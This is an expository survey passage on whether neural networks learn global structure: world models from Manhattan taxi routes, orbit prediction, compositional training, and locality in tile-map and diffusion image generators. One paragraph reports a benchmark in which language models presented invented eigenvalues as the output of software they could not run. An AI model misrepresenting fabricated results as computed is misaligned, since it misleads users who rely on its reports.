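Since Charton's experiments, researchers have found transformers that do carry out computations on a whole matrix. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained simplified transformers to fill in missing blocks of matrices. They then reduced the learned weights to a short update rule, related to Newton–Schulz, that closely reproduced the activations of every layer.

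In *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026), a transformer trained to solve systems of linear equations also improved their conditioning, although the training objective did not include it. The median condition number fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer.

These results make it more plausible that Charton's network approximated a real algorithm, but the networks in these studies differ from Charton's in important ways. They handled numbers directly instead of writing them as tokens, and in the 2026 study the researchers randomly rotated the coordinates in every layer, which discouraged tricks that depend on a particular coordinate system. Neither group extracted an algorithm from a network that writes out eigenvectors.

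Other models do produce answers that meet necessary conditions without computing them. In *LinAlg-Bench*, Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J. (2026) gave ten language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, matrix problems to solve without tools. Almost none of their answers for the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices were right. In 205 cases, a model set up the right equation, wrote that it was complex, and then presented invented eigenvalues as the output of software it could not run.

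Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 answers that they classed as ungrounded guesses. In 45% of them, the eigenvalues added up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, as true eigenvalues must, and in 85% they stayed within an upper limit on their size. The numbers 20 and 15 would pass both tests for A, even though its eigenvalues are 30 and 5. Charton's network, by contrast, got the eigenvalues right.

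*Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) applies a similar failure analysis to a problem with whole numbers, where it gives a clearer answer. The task is to replace an odd number n by (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and then halve until the result is odd. For example, 7 becomes 11, 17, 26 and then 13. In over 90% of the failures, the network's answer matched the right calculation with the wrong number of repetitions. Such a match is hard to explain by shallow patterns, and Charton and Narayanan conclude that the networks did not rely on shortcuts. But the networks learned the calculation separately for particular numbers of repetitions and were under 1% accurate on all other inputs, so they had not learned the general loop.

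A comparable test for eigenvectors would be to write each wrong vector as a combination of the true ones. If close eigenvalues amplified a numerical error, the wrong vector should be mainly a mixture of two eigenvectors with close eigenvalues. A dropped minus sign would usually produce a mixture of all five eigenvectors.

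## Legal steps without a consistent map

A route through a city is valid only if every turn follows a real street and the last one ends at the destination. Whether a turn is legal depends on where the earlier turns led. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to write routes through Manhattan as lists of compass directions. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, but a map reconstructed from their routes had streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets.

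### Taxi routes as lists of turns

Public records of New York taxi rides give the pickup and drop-off points but not the route, so Vafa and colleagues built the routes themselves on a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example consists of an origin, a destination, the direction of every move (such as N or SW) and an end marker. It omits the intersections along the way, so a model has to work out its position from the moves.

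The researchers made three training sets: 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million "noisy" shortest paths and 91 million random walks. For the noisy paths, they randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic before finding the shortest route. The model trained on shortest paths had 89 million weights, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

Between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid when the origin and destination had not been paired in training. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. All three models predicted a legal next turn in nearly 100% of cases.

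However, legal next turns are weak evidence. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A column is a legal move until it fills up. If the board has 1,000 rows, a generator that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

### Testing whether a model tracks its position

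Vafa and colleagues devised two tests of longer continuations. Suppose three two-way streets connect intersections A, B and C. One runs east from A to B, another runs east from B to C, and the third leaves A heading northeast and bends round to C.

Starting from A, the moves E, E and the single move NE both lead to C, so the same continuations are legal after either route. One such continuation is W, W, which leads back to A. A model fails the compression test if it accepts W, W after one route but not the other.

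The distinction test compares routes that end at different places. The move E is legal from both A and B, but E, E is legal only from A, because the first E leads from B to C, and no street leads east from C. A model that treated B as A could still write a legal next turn, E, but it would fail the distinction test by accepting E, E from B. The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two distinct states, some continuation is legal from only one of them, though it may be long.

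For the compression test on Manhattan, the researchers took two routes of equal length ending at the same intersection, gave both the same final destination, and had the model write 30 continuations of one route. The pair passed only if every turn in every continuation also had a probability above 1% after the other route. For the distinction test, recall is the share of real differences between two places that the model reproduced, and precision is the share of the model's differences that were real.

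| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguished different places almost perfectly, but it treated two routes to the same place differently about half the time. When the researchers compared only the next turn, it treated such routes the same 100% of the time.

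The noisy-path model was much larger than the shortest-path model and had over ten times as many training routes, but it did no better on compression. So the amount of data alone probably doesn't explain the random-walk model's lead. Random walks also contain many legal turns that no efficient route would use.

### A map rebuilt from the routes

Vafa and colleagues made the inconsistencies visible by drawing a map from each model's routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could. It added a nonexistent street only when a route took a turn that did not exist, and it picked the street that let the route continue legally for longest. The maps still looked little like Manhattan. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa says that turning right produced a completely different map of the city from turning left.

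A model with a correct map might also write inconsistent routes if it occasionally wrote a wrong turn, just as random errors could explain many of the invalid polytopes. Vafa and colleagues tested this by randomly relabelling turns in valid routes at the random-walk model's error rate. The map they rebuilt from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one than the map rebuilt from the model's routes, so the model's errors were not random.

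### Forced detours

A driver with a correct map can recover from a wrong turn. To test whether the models could, the researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with a different legal one. The destination stayed the same and remained reachable every time.

Replacing 1% of turns at random cut the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The noisy-path model did even worse. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes when half the turns were replaced, and 74% when three quarters were. That 74% fell to 51% when the replacements were the legal turns to which the model gave the lowest probability, rather than random ones.

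Models of the board game Othello showed the same dependence on training data. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when the researchers replaced 10% of its moves at random. For a model trained on synthetic games, the figures were 0.98 and 97%. Skilled players and efficient drivers avoid most legal moves, so their records contain little information about what happens after a bad one.

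### An accurate map inside the random-walk model

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their transformers were very far from recovering the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activations of the random-walk model and reached a different conclusion about it.

For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average, which gave a vector representing that intersection. On new rides, they identified the taxi's position by finding the average closest to the model's activations. This was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections.

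The model also used these vectors. Beckmann and colleagues chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination, but in different directions. They subtracted the vector for the taxi's actual position and added the vector for the other intersection. In 93% of 200 trials, the model's next move was correct for the substituted position. It never made that move without the edit, and made it in 8% of trials when they used the vectors of random intersections.

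The activations also contained information about the streets. A linear readout predicted which intersection a legal move would lead to, with 89% accuracy at intersections that the researchers had not used to fit it.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to the model losing its position on this map. Vectors for over 4,500 intersections share a small part of the activation space, so they overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the vector for another intersection can dominate, and the model favours moves that are legal at that intersection.

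This happens mostly late in long rides that are still far from their destination. In ordinary rides, 0.1% of states are at least 60 moves in with at least 20 still to go, compared with 5.4% in the rides used for the map test. These states account for 57% of the illegal turns in the map-test rides. Such errors could also explain why random misprints produced a cleaner map, since turns that are right for a different intersection form a misleading pattern and random misprints do not.

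Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors. A model that confuses two of them will often still make a legal turn, which is another reason the legality of single turns is weak evidence of a consistent map.

Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, 94 of which had failed the compression test. In every pair, the model's activations identified the correct intersection after both routes. Moving the destination farther away lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, but the activations still almost always identified the shared intersection. The low scores therefore seem to reflect errors during long continuations more than a failure to recognise that two routes had met.

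As a final check, the researchers added the correct position vector after every move. With this correction, the share of rides without an illegal turn in the map test rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, and the success rate with adversarial detours from 63% to 72%. These gains support their diagnosis, but about three quarters of the detour failures remained, so either the correction was incomplete or the model has other problems.

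For the two models trained on shortest paths, the same method identified positions reliably for only 13% and 17% of intersections. A readout that Vafa and colleagues trained separately had been over 90% accurate for these models, but they measured its accuracy over whole rides rather than counting intersections. The original conclusion still looks right for these two models. However, the random-walk model shows that inconsistent outputs do not prove that a network lacks the global structure, because the network may have learned the structure and still apply it at the wrong place.

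### Accurate orbits without a law of force

In a follow-up, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives this as

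F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The transformer's force predictions were poor. The researchers also used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions in five different samples of solar systems. They found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve the distance at all. When a model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

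The paper also reports that sequence models tend to group different states that allow the same next moves. Othello models trained to predict the board often predicted a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one.

A model can predict a planet's orbit without computing a force. Planets move in ellipses, so the model can fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue along it. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that transformers do this when they receive enough earlier positions.

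Liu and colleagues first identified a problem with the 2025 model's input, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens without indicating which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. They used ordinary numerical coordinates instead and added noise to the inputs during training, so that the model learned to tolerate its own small errors.

When the transformer received up to 100 earlier positions, a linear readout of its activations recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only two positions, the readout recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough in principle to predict the next one, because Newton's equation determines it from the current position and the one before. The version that received more positions predicted orbits more accurately.

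The experiment shows that a model can fail a test for Newton's law and still have learned a global regularity, since the ellipse is a property of the whole orbit. It does not show that a transformer would find the full law, which includes the masses. These simulations were simpler than the original ones, with one planet per sun and the same solar mass throughout, so the force depended only on the planet's position.

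### Rules that determine unseen steps

The artificial worlds of Detkov and Thomson follow exact rules (for example, "right" always undoes "left"), so a network could in principle deduce every held-out transition from the ones it saw. Nobody can deduce an unseen street in Manhattan from the streets around it, because the city follows no exact rule.

Besides this inverse rule, the researchers tested a commutative rule, under which "forward" then "right" leads to the same state as "right" then "forward". They also tested a composition rule, under which two actions in a row are equivalent to a third action, just as a parent's parent is a grandparent in a family tree.

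Both forms of training used the same paths. Suppose a path starts at 7, goes left to 3 and then left again to 5. In next-state training, the network is given 7, left, 3, left and must predict 5. In what Detkov and Thomson call compositional training, it is given 7, left, left and must predict 5 without being shown the middle state. In both cases the network must also predict 3 from 7, left, so the training targets are identical and only the inputs differ. The test questions all involve a single action, so they do not favour networks trained to combine actions.

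Detkov and Thomson found the gap between under 1% accuracy with next-state training and 96% with compositional training in transformers, recurrent networks and state-space networks. Under next-state training, making the transformer wider, the world larger or the training longer did not help. When the paths were held fixed, whether the networks learned the rule depended on the training objective.

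In 64% of the next-state networks' errors, the network gave the state that a different action would have led to. For instance, when asked where "right" leads from 3, it gave the state that "left" leads to. The networks behaved as if the two actions were the same, although the training data contradicted this at almost every state. Compositionally trained networks made the same mistake in 36% of their errors. Next-state training did generalise in worlds where two actions were identical.

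### Why hiding the middle state helps

Detkov and Thomson explain the difference with a linear model. Each state s has a vector xₛ, each action a has a matrix Mₐ, and a matrix U turns the result into a prediction. Next-state training only requires UMₐxₛ to give the right next state. Multiplying every action's matrix by the same invertible matrix G, and replacing U by UG⁻¹, leaves every prediction unchanged:

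(UG⁻¹)(GMₐ)xₛ = UMₐxₛ

But "left" followed by "right" now corresponds to GM_R GM_L instead of M_R M_L. If M_R M_L was the identity, so that the two actions cancelled out, GM_R GM_L generally is not. The training loss is the same in both cases, so minimizing it does not favor matrices that obey the rule.

Compositional training also has to fit two-step predictions. After actions a and b, the model's prediction is UM_bMₐxₛ. This should match UM_b applied to the middle state's vector, because both have the same target. A good way to achieve this is for Mₐxₛ to equal the middle state's vector, so that the result of one step can serve as the input to the next.

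Suppose this holds exactly for all the transitions in the training data. Going left from a state u and then right leads back to u, so

M_R M_L xᵤ = xᵤ

There are far more states than dimensions, so the vectors for which this holds normally span the whole space, and M_R M_L must be the identity. Now take a held-out transition in which "right" leads from s to t. The training data includes the reverse, in which "left" leads from t to s, so xₛ = M_L xₜ. It follows that

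M_R xₛ = M_R M_L xₜ = xₜ

and the model gives the right answer for a transition it has never seen.

The training encourages this shared representation but does not force it. Detkov and Thomson trained linear models on inverse worlds and measured the average cosine similarity between the result of a step and the next state's own vector. It was 0.89 with compositional training and 0.00 with next-state training. The compositional models recovered 93% of the held-out transitions, while the next-state models recovered none.

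### Loops and longer chains of inference

Compositional training failed on loops, where repeating one action leads back to the start, even when the training paths were long enough to contain a full loop.

The failure came from the world's other action, which moved states around arbitrarily. A network would need at least 1,023 dimensions to represent both actions with one shared set of state vectors, far more than these networks had. When Detkov and Thomson replaced the arbitrary action with one that left every state where it was, a transformer recovered 99% of the held-out transitions. It could therefore learn the loop, but only if the other action did not prevent a shared representation.

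Longer chains of inference were also difficult. Some held-out transitions follow directly from the training data, while others depend on another held-out transition that the network must infer first. In commutative worlds, transformers trained on two-step paths recovered 95% of the transitions that needed one inference, 49% of those that needed two, 15% of those that needed three, and 5% of those that needed four.

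Training on three-step paths raised the result for two inferences by 43 percentage points. The networks also learned the transitions in order of difficulty. When a network correctly predicted a transition that depended on others, it had nearly always learned those already. Detkov and Thomson take this as a sign that the networks apply the rule repeatedly, though slowly and with errors.

### Scanned homes and family trees

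Compositional training also outperformed next-state training on more realistic data. In 12 scanned homes, networks with 174 million weights predicted what a camera would see after a step or a quarter turn. They got 66% of the held-out views right with compositional training and 13% with next-state training.

Images contain clues of their own, because the view after a small step resembles the view before it. In an earlier test with simulated rooms, a simple program that shifted the current image and looked for the closest match got 41% to 44% right. Next-state training reached about 50%, only a little better than the program. Compositional training reached 83% on the inverse rule and 93% on the commutative rule.

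Detkov and Thomson also fine-tuned language models with 4 to 14 billion weights on articles about renamed people from Wikidata, then tested them on questions about grandparents that were not in the training questions. One set of articles named the parent in between ("her mother was Sophie, whose father was Andrew"), and the other did not ("her mother's father was Andrew"). Models trained on the second set averaged 81% on the held-out questions, while those trained on the first averaged 0%, although their articles contained the same facts.

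The second wording nearly states the answer, since a mother's father is by definition a maternal grandfather. In the artificial worlds, removing the training paths that contained a similar hint cut the accuracy of compositional training from 92% to 50%, while next-state training failed with or without those paths. In a smaller experiment, neither wording taught language models to infer that someone is their parent's child. Parents in that data had 2.5 children on average, so going from a child to a parent and back often led to a sibling.

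Wrong inferences about unseen transitions can make plans fail. In one scanned home, Detkov and Thomson set goals whose shortest routes all used a held-out transition. A planner using the next-state model's predictions failed to reach 40% of them because it planned through transitions that did not exist. A planner using only the transitions in the training data took longer routes but failed to reach 4%.

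### Changing the objective on the taxi routes

On the taxi routes, changing the objective has had a smaller effect. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) used the random-walk routes and added a second task to next-token training. The model also had to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next move. When three quarters of the turns were replaced at random, 95% of its routes were valid, compared with 85% for a model trained only on next tokens. Its compression score was 0.71, compared with 0.65.

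A model that predicted several moves ahead also wrote valid routes 95% of the time under detours, but its compression score was 0.64. Teoh and colleagues trained all their models for six passes over the data because they found that performance had not settled after one pass, the number used in the 2024 study.

Beckmann and colleagues compared two such models and found that adding the internal-state task clearly improved the internal map, raising the accuracy of their street readout from 82% to 95%. But navigation success with adversarial detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

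Predicting further ahead can also create false connections. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, show this with two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. They trained a small linear model to predict both the next state and the one after it. Because C and D both lead to E, training on the first path also strengthened a connection from A to D, which never occurs in the data. Training on the next state alone did not have this effect. As a remedy, they train the model's forecasts to match the internal states it reaches at each later step, as well as the right tokens.

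## What a strictly local generator of maps and images cannot do

The networks described so far could draw on everything they had written, so only experiments could show whether they tracked a global property. A local generator uses only nearby inputs, and some properties are out of its reach however it is trained. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi prove this in *Infinite Worlds from One Example* for tile maps that must resemble a single example everywhere. The ten-token baseline in the polytope experiment was less restricted than a local generator, because the tokens it read were its own earlier output and could pass information along.

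### Maps made from one example

Many games build unbounded worlds from seeded noise. The program computes a random-looking number for each cell from a seed and the cell's coordinates, then uses the nearby numbers to decide what the cell contains. It can produce any region on demand, and two computers with the same seed produce the same world.

Wave Function Collapse, a program that Maxim Gumin released in 2016, generates a map from a small picture drawn by a designer. Every small window of the map, such as a 3 × 3 block of cells, must occur somewhere in that picture. The program fills the map in an order that depends on what it has already placed, and restarts if it reaches a contradiction, so it cannot compute a distant region separately from the rest of the map. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi asked whether a local generator could obey the same rule about windows.

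They call a window forbidden if it does not occur in the example. If the example is a brick wall that repeats every four rows, with one row of mortar and three of brick, no window in it shows a mortar row ending or stepping up or down. So in a map without forbidden windows, a mortar row runs on forever, and every row keeps the same position relative to the mortar along its whole length. That position is the row's type, and the wall has four types.

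Such a map is valid if every window in it is valid, so it can be checked locally. Validity is therefore not a global property by the definition in the first section. Producing a valid map is harder than checking one, because all the cells in a row have to agree on the row's type, however far apart they are.

### Why distant cells disagree

Suppose each cell has its own independent random number, and the generator sets each cell by applying one fixed rule to the numbers within r cells of it. If one 3 × 3 window is 2r + 3 cells to the right of another on the same row, the two windows depend on separate sets of random numbers, so their row types are independent.

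If the generator matches the example, each of the four types has probability 1/4, and the two windows have different types with probability 3/4. When they differ, the stretch from one to the other must contain a forbidden window, because the type cannot change along a row of valid windows. The stretch contains 2r + 4 windows. If a share ε of all windows is forbidden, the stretch contains (2r + 4)ε forbidden windows on average. The probability that it contains at least one cannot exceed this average, so (2r + 4)ε is at least 3/4.

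The general bound, for windows of N × N cells, is

ε(2r + N + 1) + δ ≥ κ

Here δ measures how far the generator's window frequencies are from the example's, as the largest difference between the two in the probability of any set of windows. The constant κ is 1 minus the share of the example's windows that have the most common type. It is 0.75 for the wall with four equally common types and about 0.67 for the paper's own brick wall.

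With κ = 0.75, N = 3 and δ = 0, at least 3.1% of the windows are forbidden at r = 10 (0.75/24) and at least 0.37% at r = 100 (0.75/204). On a map of 256 × 256 cells, 0.37% is about 240 forbidden windows.

The bound includes δ because a generator can avoid forbidden windows by producing less varied output. If the bricks are at least three cells wide, the example contains a window of plain brick, so an all-brick map contains no forbidden windows. But the map's window frequencies differ from the example's by at least 0.75. A railway generator that produces only one easy kind of loop avoids errors in the same way.

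A simple construction shows that the bound depends on r in the right way. Each cell draws a random priority and a random starting position in the endlessly repeated example. Every cell then finds the cell with the lowest priority within distance r and copies the example from that cell's starting position. The map becomes a patchwork of perfect copies, with forbidden windows only at the seams. At most 4(N − 1)/(2r + N) of all windows are forbidden, or 3.9% for N = 3 and r = 100. Like the bound, this upper limit falls in proportion to 1/r, so a better design can improve the constant but not the rate.

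Adding layers or steps does not remove the problem. A second theorem covers generators with no limit on r, provided that they apply the same rule everywhere to independent random numbers. If such a generator leaves no forbidden windows, then δ is at least κ. In a valid map, each infinite row has a single type. That type cannot depend on independent local randomness, which averages out along the row, so a given row must have the same type in practically every world. Since the same rule applies to every row, all rows have that same type.

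The theorem also applies to convolutional diffusion models, whose networks use the same local filters everywhere. It holds for any number of steps if the model runs on an unbounded map. On a finite image, networks usually pad the edges with zeros, which can provide information about a cell's position.

### Giving distant cells a shared input

A generator can avoid the bound if distant cells receive some of the same information. For the brick wall, a program can draw a sequence of row types from the seed, give every cell the type of its row, and still compute any region separately. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also prove that a generator whose output has no forbidden windows can vary the row types from one world to another only if it receives randomness shared along whole rows.

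The researchers wrote a program that searches an example for quantities that valid windows carry over any distance. It found such a quantity in 13 of the 52 public examples for Wave Function Collapse. All 13 were among the 21 examples on which the output of a network with independent random numbers stayed far from valid. The researchers had developed the search on these examples, but when they ran it on 27 examples from other programs, it again picked out only difficult ones.

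They could supply the quantity for 12 of the 13. Eight needed row types. The other four had a pattern that repeats at a fixed interval, so they gave each cell its coordinates modulo that interval.

The researchers trained two kinds of generator on each example. One was a neural cellular automaton, a small network that updated every cell 32 times, each time from its immediate neighbours. The other was a convolutional diffusion model with 50 steps, in which each cell depended on noise up to 300 cells away. A repair program then re-solved the area around each remaining forbidden window. The researchers counted a generator as valid on an example if every test map, after repair, had at most one forbidden window in a thousand.

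With the shared input, the automaton was valid on 10 of the 12 examples and the diffusion model on 8. With independent random numbers, neither was valid on any. The automaton's input also included ordinary game noise, some of it shared over blocks and whole rows. With that noise alone, the automaton was valid on 5.

Much of the automaton's validity came from repair. Before repair, its output was valid on only 4 of the 52 examples, and where it ended up valid, repair had rewritten a median of 18% of the cells. Repair could not fix the output of generators that had only independent random numbers, because no filling can join two parts of a row that lie outside the repaired area and have different types.

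The theorem does not directly imply the failures with independent numbers. After repair, a cell can depend on random numbers up to 804 cells away, and at that radius the minimum rate of forbidden windows set by the theorem is below one in 2,000, which would pass the test. The diffusion model's failures are also weak evidence by themselves, because without the shared input it failed on most of the easier examples too. Its results before repair are more informative. On the brick wall, the shared input reduced the share of forbidden windows from 22% to 1.2%.

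The input supplied the row types, so the networks did not have to work them out. On 10 of the 12 examples, simple programs that copied pieces of the example according to the same input left no forbidden windows, without any learning or repair. The automaton's contribution was variety, as on the brick wall, where none of the rows it wrote inside the courses of brick occurs in the example. On three of the repeating patterns, though, its output was just the example tiled.

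Volz, Justesen and colleagues (2020) found a similar remedy in an earlier study of game levels, *Capturing Local and Global Patterns in Procedural Content Generation via Machine Learning*. They trained generators on 504 levels of the puzzle game Candy Crush Saga, at least half of which are perfectly symmetric about one axis. A model that generated each tile based on its four neighbours reproduced the symmetry poorly. Adding the tiles at the mirrored positions as inputs improved the results.

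### Images as mosaics of training patches

The same question applies to image generators, but less exactly, because nobody can list the permitted windows of a photograph. A diffusion model learns to predict a clean image from a noisy one. If it did this perfectly on a finite training set, it could only reproduce the training images, because the noisy images could only have come from those.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains why convolutional models produce new images anyway. These models update each pixel using only the patch around it, and apply the same rule at every location. Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. This denoiser requires no training. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding noisy patch with every patch in the training images, then moves the pixel's value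 towards the values at the centres of the best-matching patches.

Different parts of the image can end up matching patches from different training images. At the end, every pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a locally consistent patch mosaic.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. In the final image, each pixel only has to have the majority colour of the patch around it. An image that is black on the left and white on the right meets this condition, because even beside the border, at least six of the nine pixels in a pixel's patch have its colour. The condition therefore allows images that mix the two colours, though neither training image does.

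The mosaic condition is looser than the rule for tile maps because it allows mixed patches along the border, which occur in neither training image. In the terms of the lower bound, colour is a quantity that valid windows carry over any distance, and the border consists of forbidden windows.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their calculated denoiser and to trained networks, then compared the resulting images. They chose the patch size for each step by fitting it to the trained network. The fitted size started large and shrank as the noise decreased. For the best network on each of four sets of small images, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96.

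The theory also reproduced a familiar error. Networks trained on small pictures of clothing drew trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the calculated denoiser drew similar ones from the same noise. In the last part of the process, each pixel depended on a region less than about five pixels wide. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that the process determined whether each part of the image became a leg without any information about how many legs there already were.

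The lower bound for tile maps does not make such errors inevitable. In a picture 28 pixels wide, the early steps use large patches, and information can cross the whole image over many steps. The extra legs come from the trained network using so little of the image in the late steps, which set the details.

The edges of the image also provide useful information about each pixel's position. Networks trained on handwritten digits with the edges wrapped around, which removed this information, produced images that looked more like textures and less like separate digits. The theory also predicted this.

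### Why trained denoisers act locally

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the design of convolutional networks. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that it comes mainly from the training images. Transformers can use the whole image, and many convolutional networks can in principle, but both learned to rely on nearby pixels when trained on CIFAR10, a varied set of small photographs.

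Their explanation starts from the best linear denoiser, known as the Wiener filter. It splits an image into principal components, which are patterns of pixels that vary together across the training set. Apart from an overall rescaling, it then multiplies each component by

λ² / (λ² + σ²)

where λ² is the component's variance in the training images and σ² is the variance of the noise. A component with variance 4 is halved when the noise variance is also 4, but keeps 99% of its strength when the noise variance is 0.04.

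In ordinary photographs, the components with the most variance are broad and smooth. When noise is high, the filter keeps only these, so it estimates each pixel by averaging over a wide area. As the noise decreases, all the factors approach 1 and the filter relies increasingly on the pixel itself. The area used to estimate each pixel shrank in the same way in the trained networks.

On centred photographs of faces, however, the region that influenced a pixel in the networks' output depended on the pixel's position, and the region's shape followed correlations between distant features such as the two eyes.

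Lukoianov and colleagues also deliberately created a long-range correlation by adding a faint W to every CIFAR10 image, in the same place but in a random colour each time. A convolutional network trained on these images used the whole W to estimate a pixel within it. The W's colour resembles a row type in that distant pixels share it and it varies between images. Distance alone therefore does not prevent a network from learning a connection, if the network can take input from across the image and the connection explains enough of the variation between images.

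The researchers used this idea to replace Kamb and Ganguli's square patches with regions calculated from the training images. The table shows how well each method predicted the outputs of one trained convolutional network, measured by average r² over 128 images.

| Prediction from | CIFAR10 | Faces | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch mosaics (Kamb and Ganguli) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
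| Regions calculated from the data | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| The same network, trained again | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The patch mosaics did far worse here than in Kamb and Ganguli's own tests. The figures are not directly comparable, because the two studies used different networks and one reports averages while the other reports medians. Still, the near-perfect fit evidently does not extend to every convolutional model. Even the best calculated prediction fell well short of a second training run, so part of what these networks do remains unexplained.

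*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* also approximates trained networks by combining local denoisers. It cites earlier findings that networks with different designs tend to produce similar images when trained on the same data, which fits the view that the data matter more than the design. Lukoianov and colleagues accept that design still affects image quality.

A local denoiser is sometimes enough. According to *Infinite Worlds from One Example*, the theory in *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) implies that local denoising works if its radius is somewhat larger than the data's Markov length, and fails where that length becomes infinite. The Markov length is roughly the distance beyond which other pixels add almost nothing to what a pixel's surroundings already reveal about it.

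### The sun and the length of a shadow

Some rules connect distant features by an exact relation. Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, tested this with simple drawings of a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. The sun, the top of the pole and the end of the shadow must lie on one straight line. If the sun is a horizontal distance l₁ from the pole and a height h₁ above its top, a pole of height h₂ casts a shadow of length l₂, where

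l₁h₂ = l₂h₁

For example, if a pole is 4 pixels high and the sun is 10 pixels to its left and 5 above its top, the shadow should extend 8 pixels to the right. A 6-pixel shadow on the right is a near miss. It meets the necessary condition that the sun and shadow are on opposite sides of the pole, which Han and colleagues call the coarse rule, but it breaks the exact rule because it is too short.

They trained a diffusion model on drawings that all obeyed the exact rule, then generated 2,000 new ones. About 30% lacked a recognisable sun, pole or shadow. Among the rest, only one broke the coarse rule, but the shadow lengths did not follow the exact rule. Measured the same way, the training drawings followed it almost perfectly, so measurement error does not explain the difference.

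Three other tasks gave the same result. In one, the model had to draw two touching circles with radii in the ratio √2 to 1. It always drew circles of different sizes, but followed the ratio even less closely than it had followed the shadow rule. Larger training sets, higher resolution and transformer designs did not change the overall conclusion.

These drawings were only 32 pixels wide, so limited reach is an unlikely explanation. The training objective, which measures error pixel by pixel, may be a better one. If a shadow is one pixel thick, making it 6 pixels long instead of 8 changes only two of the image's 1,024 pixels, while putting it on the wrong side changes many more.

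Han and colleagues also proved, for a simplified setting with a two-layer network, that the error on the exact rule does not shrink to zero under the usual training. To reduce this error, they trained a classifier to distinguish drawings that obey the exact rule from those that obey only the coarse one, and used it to guide the sampling. This gave a limited improvement because the classifier had trouble detecting such small differences.

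### What attention changes

Attention layers let every part of an image draw directly on every other part, so a model that has them is not a local generator. Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Origins of Creativity in Attention-Based Diffusion Models*, tested their effect on images containing four pairs of colours. Each first colour has the same partner throughout an image, so if red goes with blue in one corner, it must go with blue everywhere, but the partners vary between images. A small convolutional model did poorly at keeping the pairs consistent, and adding a single attention layer improved its consistency.

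Kamb and Ganguli compared their patch mosaics with images from a larger CIFAR10 model with attention layers. The mosaics matched the model's images with a median r² of about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the theory that the model only reproduces training images. In the most common type of result, the model's image strongly resembled the mosaic but showed a more coherent object, as if attention had formed it from the patches. Other images were as incoherent as their mosaics.

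Large image models seem to need less long-range attention than they have. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) replaced all the self-attention layers in the image generator Stable Diffusion with attention limited to windows 13 positions wide. The model still produced coherent images.

This is consistent with the lower bound, because the altered model was still not strictly local. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) restricted attention in a similar way in two other large models, and notes that information still travels beyond the window through successive layers. The class label or text prompt also remained available to every part of the image.

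A prompt is therefore a shared input, like the row types in the brick wall. If it specifies one dog, every region of the image receives that information. But a prompt usually doesn't specify the exact direction of the light, so the model has to keep the shadows consistent without it.

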